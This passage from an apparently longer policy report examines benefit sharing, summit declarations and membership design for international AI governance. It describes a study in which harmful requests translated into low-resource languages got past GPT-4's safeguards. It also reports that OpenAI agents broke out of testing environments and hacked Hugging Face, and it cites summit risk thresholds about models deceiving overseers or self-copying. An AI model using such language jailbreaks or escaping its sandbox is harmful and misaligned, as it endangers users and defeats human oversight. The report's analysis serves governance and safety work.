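| Money | Only future payments | Donors often break their promises |

Some of these limits are severe. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022. Dennis and colleagues point out that money is the most flexible offer, since a government can spend it on whatever it lacks, but only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

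Price is also an obstacle to using AI. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average annual income per person in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might pretend to live there to get the discount. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a public-private partnership to widen access to the most advanced systems. Such a partnership could negotiate lower prices on behalf of many countries.

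Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would tie chip imports to AI regulation certified by an international agency. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards. The agreement would need active support from only a few governments, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making the chips. The threat of losing access would last, since a country that stockpiled chips would soon fall behind. The agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy.

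The chip agreement mostly raises the penalty for staying out. Permission to buy chips at the market price is a benefit only if the state could not buy them before. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could introduce new controls and then present relaxing them as a gift. Belfield acknowledges that critics may call the agreement unfair, as they do the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent losing access. A reasonable test is to compare the offer with what the state could buy before the restrictions began.

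In their 2025 treaty review, Scholefield and colleagues consider three incentives for states to join: joint research, benefit sharing and limits on trade with uncertified states. They find benefit sharing and trade limits the most promising, partly because earlier research found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Yet the treaty they recommend contains neither. Its provisions cover computing thresholds, audits, reporting and verification, so a state with no frontier laboratory has few reasons to sign beyond its own concern about the risks.

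### What governments and companies have funded

Governments have announced some money for AI in developing countries, but very little compared with what companies spend on frontier AI.

- In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million ($100 million) to AI for development in Africa.
- In 2024 the United States announced a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with $100 million for training and wider access. Washington closed its main aid agency the following year, so it is doubtful that all of this arrived.
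- The US export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI.
- Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, which includes an innovation laboratory in Nairobi.

Belfield reports that France's national AI commission had proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation similar to the proposed fund, with $400 million in commitments. It supports public-interest AI generally, so only part of the money will reach developing countries.

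Dennis and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme. The newer offers described earlier, including China's 5,000 training places and the regional computing pools proposed at Bridgetown, do not clearly change this. Unlike the ozone fund, none of them pays states for the cost of following a rule, since no binding agreement yet requires states to follow one on AI safety.

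### Would sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

The most serious objection to AI benefit sharing is that it could increase the dangers an agreement is meant to control. The ozone fund gave countries equipment that did less damage than what it replaced. But a capable AI model that helps a hospital can also help someone attack the hospital's computers or design a pathogen. More chips could let new laboratories compete at the frontier, and the competition may tempt all laboratories there to test less. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from some kinds of sharing could outweigh the benefits, and that poor countries might suffer most because they have fewer means to respond.

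The objection applies most strongly to downloadable weights and large numbers of chips. A developer can instead host the model on its own computers and let people abroad use it over the internet, which AI researchers call structured access. The developer can then limit what customers do, look for signs of misuse and cut off offenders. Cloud companies could also check whether a customer is using shared computing power for a forbidden training run. Neither method is foolproof, since customers can disguise what they are doing or use the model's answers to train another model.

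Hosted access reduces the danger by leaving control with the supplier, but that control worries many recipients. When Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, even NATO lost access. A ministry that had accepted burdensome inspections in return for such access would have lost it overnight. An agreement could promise notice before any cut-off and let the recipient suspend its own duties if access ended without good cause, as the ozone treaty protected states when funding failed. A supplier would still want to act immediately if it discovered an attack, so the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an emergency.

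Sharing safety tools is less risky. Rich states could provide tests in local languages, software for finding security flaws, and specialists to help a government respond to incidents. Some of these tools are also dangerous, because attackers can use the same software to find flaws. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications in areas such as health and farming, which raise fewer security concerns. But a government that mainly wants an AI industry may not accept a limit on AI training in exchange for applications like these.

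A third reply is to supply benefits only to states that accept safeguards, such as inspections of the data centres that house shared chips. These safeguards make misuse easier to detect, but they also make the donor a supervisor, and recipients may ask why inspectors do not visit American and Chinese data centres on the same terms. Equal inspections would address that complaint better than more aid would.

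Once a comparable open-weight model is out, hosted access to a closed model adds little danger, which weakens the objection to offering it, but the access is also worth much less to the state receiving it. Suppose a state needs benefits worth 3 to take part and values early access at 3. Once an open model catches up, the access may be worth only 1, and the state has a reason to leave. Suppliers would have to keep offering newer models or add something that lasts, such as trained staff.

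### Where the comparison with ozone fails

Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a moderate cost, and their customers hardly noticed. Once a factory had new equipment, its owner had little reason to go back. A state that gives up training powerful models has no cheap substitute for them. It may be able to rent a foreign model, but renting does not give it an AI industry or independence from suppliers. If AI becomes more valuable each year, the gain from breaking the agreement also grows, and a payment that was enough when the state signed may be too small five years later.

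Companies hold the key technology in both cases, but their interests differ. A CFC ban created a market for DuPont's substitutes, so the company could profit when more countries joined. AI companies might also welcome new customers, but they would lose money if they supplied models below cost, and a limit on training could restrict their main product. Governments would have to pay these companies or compel them to supply the benefits. Compelling a company to serve foreigners at low prices for decades is much harder than stopping it from serving them, as Washington did.

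Cheating is also harder to detect with AI. Air samples revealed the Chinese CFC emissions from hundreds of kilometres away, but a copied model leaves no trace that can be measured from a distance.

The ozone fund is a better guide for AI duties whose costs can be calculated. Registering chips, inspecting data centres and running an incident team require salaries, software and training, which a fund could pay for much as the ozone fund paid for factory equipment. The $240 million that ozone donors set aside for three years would be roughly $600 million in 2026 prices. If the average AI safety institute's budget of $10 million is a yearly figure, a $600 million fund could run about twenty institutes for three years. Compensating India or the UAE for agreeing not to build a frontier industry could cost far more, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much.

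## Whether wider membership slows or strengthens AI risk controls

A fund like the ozone treaty's could bring many more states into an AI agreement, but donors would waste their money if the new members weakened the agreement's controls. Whether wider membership would weaken them depends partly on the type of harm. Some harm comes from whichever capable developer is least careful, so the states that matter most are the few that can build or host frontier AI. Other harm becomes visible only when people use a system, so many more states matter.

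### Weakest links and many observers

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by whose efforts decide the outcome. One country that deflects an asteroid protects everybody, so a single best effort is enough. Limiting carbon emissions depends on total effort. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Vaccinators had cleared smallpox from nearly the whole world before the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Barrett puts problems of mutual restraint, such as nuclear testing, in a separate group. A ban on releasing dangerous AI models requires mutual restraint and also depends on the weakest link, since one release can undo everyone else's caution.

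Suppose seven laboratories can build a model that would do great harm without safeguards. Each year, six of them have a 1 per cent chance of releasing it carelessly and the seventh has a 20 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one careless release in a year is about 25 per cent. Halving the risk at all six of the more careful laboratories lowers that total to 22 per cent, while halving it at the seventh alone lowers it to 15 per cent.

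A government without a frontier AI laboratory cannot change these numbers much by joining. Most such laboratories are in the United States and China, so weakest-link reasoning gives Malawi little claim to help set limits on training. That reasoning and the experience of Kyoto's exemptions are both good reasons to admit India and the UAE early.

Wider membership can improve the detection of dangerous faults. Suppose an update makes a popular medical chatbot give dangerous advice in certain situations, and each country that monitors it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing within a month. With ten countries monitoring it, the chance that at least one notices is 40 per cent, and with fifty it is 92 per cent. The second figure is too high if the countries use the same language and the same tests, because they will tend to miss the same things. Adding countries unlike the existing members would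 therefore help more than adding similar ones.

The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus shows that observers in distant countries are valuable and that other governments can easily discourage them from reporting what they find. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the variant in November 2021 and quickly told the world. Within days, many rich countries had banned travel from southern Africa. A government that expects similar treatment after reporting an AI incident may keep quiet. AI incidents are also harder to investigate than a virus because the AI company usually holds the records of what its model did, while any well-equipped laboratory can sequence a virus from a sample.

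### Five summit texts

The AI summits since 2023 are a rough test of whether more signatories mean weaker safety commitments. The table compares five texts from four summits.

| Text | Signatories | Risks named | Most concrete undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Support a research network on frontier safety |
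| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No specific frontier danger | Develop a network for safety science |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical and biological weapons, evading human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Information integrity, market concentration, effects on jobs and energy | Start a platform for public-interest AI |
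| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Security and trust, as one of seven themes | None; the principles are voluntary |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), whose signatories included China, India, Nigeria and Rwanda, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories but covered such harm the least. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. Judging only by the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, wider membership might seem to have diluted the safety content.

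The two texts from the AI Seoul Summit, both in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), suggest that wider membership need not weaken risk controls. Singapore was the only Global South country among the ten whose leaders signed the first text, which has little detail on frontier dangers. A day later, ministers from 27 countries, eleven of them in the Global South by region, signed the second. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, deceived its overseers or copied itself without permission. Ministers usually go into more detail than leaders, which explains part of the difference. Still, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico accepted more specific language than the smaller group had. China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit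 to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Developing states don't obviously explain the change in Paris either. The Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) list has 36 countries that were not among Bletchley's original signatories. Only nine of them are in the Global South, and nearly all the others are European. The Global South's share fell from 12 of 28 countries at Bletchley to 19 of 58 in Paris (counting China, Singapore and the Gulf states as Global South).

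The hosts' priorities explain more. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) noted that France had added subjects such as work and culture. They thought this could attract more participants but might entangle the summits in broader disputes, and they recommended keeping advanced AI at the centre. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by Paris, but the Paris statement contains none. It praises the earlier summits and notes their voluntary commitments.

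India's priorities also differed from Britain's. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says that India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The opening principle of *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is "Welfare for all, Happiness for all".

American policy also mattered. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025), but their reasons differed. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that both countries endorsed the vaguer New Delhi text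 a year later. American support did not restore the safety content, and the voluntary wording may have made the text easier for the United States to accept.

Membership and agenda are hard to separate completely, because a host that wants many signatures has reason to choose subjects everyone can agree on. Five texts are also a small sample. But France hosted both the February 2025 summit and a November 2026 meeting that was mostly about frontier safety. By then, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Such events probably affected the French agenda more than any change in the guest list.

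### The Finland–Norway appeal

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal that asked for more than any of the summit texts. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and the first signatories.

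The list has leaders or ministers from twenty countries, plus the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries; the Finnish list includes both Finland's president and its prime minister. Six of the twenty countries are in the Global South by region: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not on the list.

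These signatures count against the idea that developing states will generally push for weaker controls, but the UAE's is better evidence than Kenya's. Kenya has no frontier laboratory, so mandatory testing would burden it very little and might make the models its citizens use safer. The UAE has more to lose from strict rules because it has its own model developers and is building some of the world's largest data centres. However, the appeal it signed is not binding.

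The signatories also wanted to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and asked that countries in all regions have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A government could support strict testing while asking for help to take part in it. By the Bridgetown summit two months later, 32 states supported the appeal, but neither the United States nor China had been among the first to sign. Without those two countries, no testing rule can do much to constrain the least careful frontier developer.

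### The Paris declaration of November 2026

President Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a narrower agreement that included companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also added verification to the matters that needed quick results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Macron gave his figure of 18 leaders at Bridgetown two weeks later.

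Of the nine governments that signed Macron's Paris Call, only Bahrain and Sierra Leone were from the Global South. The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

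The signatories made three main sets of commitments:

- Governments, researchers and companies would develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
- Developers would disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training.
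- Everyone would work on sharing information about serious incidents, and governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The public repository could include testing tools and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards. It could be the most useful part for a country like Sierra Leone, which would otherwise have to pay for the tests or do without them. The shutdown commitment would protect Sierra Leone less, since it does not cover models that people there have downloaded.

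The signatories also committed to comply strictly with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. A state without such an authority would have to create one or adopt another country's standards. The signatories wanted legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Barbados wanted something similar at Bridgetown, but the declaration gives no victim a right to compensation.

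Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was weak, and that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Nine governments could not agree on a demanding text, or chose not to, so keeping a group small does not make its rules strict. The larger group of Finland–Norway signatories called for mandatory tests, while the Paris developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The comparison is somewhat unfair to Paris, because governments can ask companies for strict tests more easily than companies can accept them, and some of the leading laboratories signed in Paris.

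### Why other countries' languages matter to everyone

Weakest-link reasoning leads to a different result when applied to language. People who want a model's help with a crime can write to it in any language it understands, so its safeguards are only as good as they are in the language where they are weakest. Someone in Chicago who speaks no Zulu could still send it a request in Zulu.

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach tested whether translating harmful requests could get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4. They used ordinary translation software to put 520 requests into less-used languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but for 79 per cent of them, at least one of the translations produced a harmful answer. Developers have since improved their safeguards,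 so these figures are weak evidence about today's models. However, the UN scientific panel's findings on African languages and Caribbean creoles show that the problem persists.

In an exercise led by Singapore's institute, the Network's members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as prompts meant to bypass the models' safeguards. A second AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked the grades. The safeguards generally worked somewhat less well outside English, though the difference varied by language and type of harm. The AI grader and the human reviewers also disagreed more in some cases than in others. A laboratory that relies on automated grading could therefore wrongly conclude that its model is safe in a language none of its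 staff can read.

After this kind of work, the Network's members agreed that safeguards "may work differently depending on where and how a system is used", as AISI puts it. Kenya's membership made it easier to test Kiswahili. But the members also tested Telugu, although India is outside the Network, so a small group can cover some missing languages by finding people who speak them. This is harder when a test also requires knowledge of local institutions, such as how a moneylender in Hyderabad would approach a victim.

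Outside frontier AI, local evaluators have found problems that developers missed or did not publish. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three audits in India which found that commercial face and speech recognition services performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. In Buenos Aires, examiners working under a court order found that a facial recognition system restricted to a list of fugitives had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Laboratory accuracy tests would not have revealed this. A court declared the system unconstitutional.

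Auditors with local knowledge still need access to the system they want to audit. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana used to match people's records, but could not get access. Membership in the Network would not have helped, since the state government controlled the system.

### What more members could cost

The most familiar drawback of wider membership is delay when decisions require consensus, as in the climate talks in Copenhagen and Antalya. A closer parallel to AI is autonomous weapons, which governments began discussing in 2014 under a UN weapons convention that works by consensus. By the end of 2025 they had agreed on eleven non-binding principles but no treaty. Military powers such as Russia were among the most reluctant, so admitting fewer poor countries would not have solved the problem.

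In October 1996, Canada avoided the consensus rule by inviting governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the usual forum. Fourteen months later, 122 states signed the treaty, many of them developing states with mines on their own territory. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

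A large group of willing states could probably agree on a strict frontier AI treaty as quickly as states agreed on the landmine treaty. The landmine treaty did a great deal of good without the largest powers because many countries made and used landmines. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would restrict very few of the developers that matter today. If a signatory later built a frontier industry, it would face the same temptation to leave that Finland faced with the landmine treaty.

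New members may also have different priorities. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than half of one per cent of this, or about $21 million at most, is for oversight and governance. Brazil may well want an AI body to spend its time on computing power and skills. These are reasonable aims, but if an institute with a few dozen staff took them on, it would have less time to test whether models can help with biological weapons. Without new members, though, the institute could neglect harms that already occur.

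Security is the best argument for keeping some membership narrow. Test results can reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards or which part of a weapon design it explains best. If every agency that receives such a result has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten agencies and 63 per cent with a hundred. Each added recipient raises the chance of a leak, just as each added observer raises the chance of detecting an incident.

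Leaks can come from rich countries too, and most safety information is much less dangerous than this. An institute can tell all members that a model crossed a threshold without sending them the prompts that proved it. The Paris signatories promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, but did not say who decides what is sensitive. Without an outside check, an institute could withhold results that merely embarrass a company.

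The United States has recently joined some developing states in protecting sensitive technology. On 16 November, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that ten countries, including India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, had signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. Security therefore does not require a body to exclude the whole Global South. However, all four of these states are useful to the American supply chain, and a poorer country with equally careful officials may never be invited.

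### American objections to global governance

An AI body with wider membership could also lose American participation. At the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. His warning was consistent with the AI declaration launched at the Pax Silica summit in June. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who presented the declaration, urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China is more open to international oversight if it takes place within the UN.

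Admitting every country would make the controls on frontier developers much weaker if it deterred the United States from joining, but the United States seems to object mainly to outside authority over American companies, whatever the number of members. It has not signed the small Paris declaration, yet it belongs to the Network, which issues voluntary guidance, and it endorsed the New Delhi principles alongside more than 80 other countries. On this evidence, leaving out Ghana or Peru would not by itself persuade the United States to accept binding controls.

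### Designs that divide the work

An institution can give different states different roles. The table compares four designs that would let it include more states without sharing every secret with them or waiting for all of them to agree.

| Design | Problem it solves | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Small technical group with open standards | Keeps work fast and dangerous details secret | Members choose what to test and see unreleased models |
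| Regional seats | Brings in each region without a huge meeting | One delegate speaks for governments that disagree |
| Observer rights | Lets outsiders see how members reach decisions | Observers have no vote and must pay to attend |
| Staged membership | Rewards states that build expertise | States that cannot afford the first steps stay outside |

Internet engineers write technical standards through an open process that could be a model for AI. Anyone can read a draft, join the discussion and suggest changes, without belonging to a government or paying for membership. In practice, many regular participants work for large technology companies, because they need someone to pay for their time. An AI standards body could similarly publish its draft testing methods and explain why it rejected comments from outsiders. That would give a new institute in Dhaka some influence over guidance that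 it can already download, but no access to unreleased models.

Regional seats work best when the states in a region want similar things. At the International Monetary Fund, three of the 25 executive directors represent about 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. An African seat on an AI safety body would be awkward to share because Kenya's president signed the appeal for mandatory testing, while Nigeria told the UN that fear should not govern AI policy. Two or three rotating seats would reduce the problem. They would work better if a regional institute, as Orembo proposes, did the technical work for them.

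Observers would mainly gain information. They could learn why members chose a threshold and prepare their own regulators before it took effect. Members could still ask them to leave during discussions of dangerous test results. The record of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee suggests that observers gain more influence when members must respond to their advice. Giving written reasons for each response would take an AI body little effort.

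Velasco and colleagues propose a version of staged membership for the AI summits, with one track for advanced AI and a wider one for how AI can serve the public interest. States would qualify for the first track through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expertise or regulation, and leading AI companies would join them. This group would set the agenda on advanced AI, and only its members could bid to host or vote on the host. Velasco and colleagues want hosting to rotate among regions where possible, but it could not reach Africa if no African state had qualified for the first track. Most developing states would also be limited to the discussion of benefits, even though their languages and incident reports matter to the discussion of dangers too. The seriousness of this problem would depend on the qualifying criteria. Brazil or Kenya might qualify through regulation,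 but neither would do so soon if frontier capabilities were required.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, has staged membership. Any UN member can join, but a newcomer gets a vote only after carrying out substantial research in Antarctica. India sent its first expedition in 1981, joined the treaty in August 1983 and got a vote the following month. Malaysia spent years criticising the treaty at the UN as a rich countries' club before joining in 2011. The research requirement gave India a clear route to a vote, but it favoured governments that could afford ships and a research station. The stakes for outsiders were lower than with AI, because Antarctica has no permanent population, whereas people everywhere use AI models.

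An AI body could require applicants for full membership to run a competent testing team, report incidents and protect confidential results. It should apply the same security test to France as to Kenya, or staged membership would only provide a technical excuse for existing exclusions. It could also let every state report incidents from the first day, since a delay would leave everyone less informed. If a testing institute costs about $10 million a year, ten small states could share one for $1 million each and qualify together, though they would probably have to share a vote as well.
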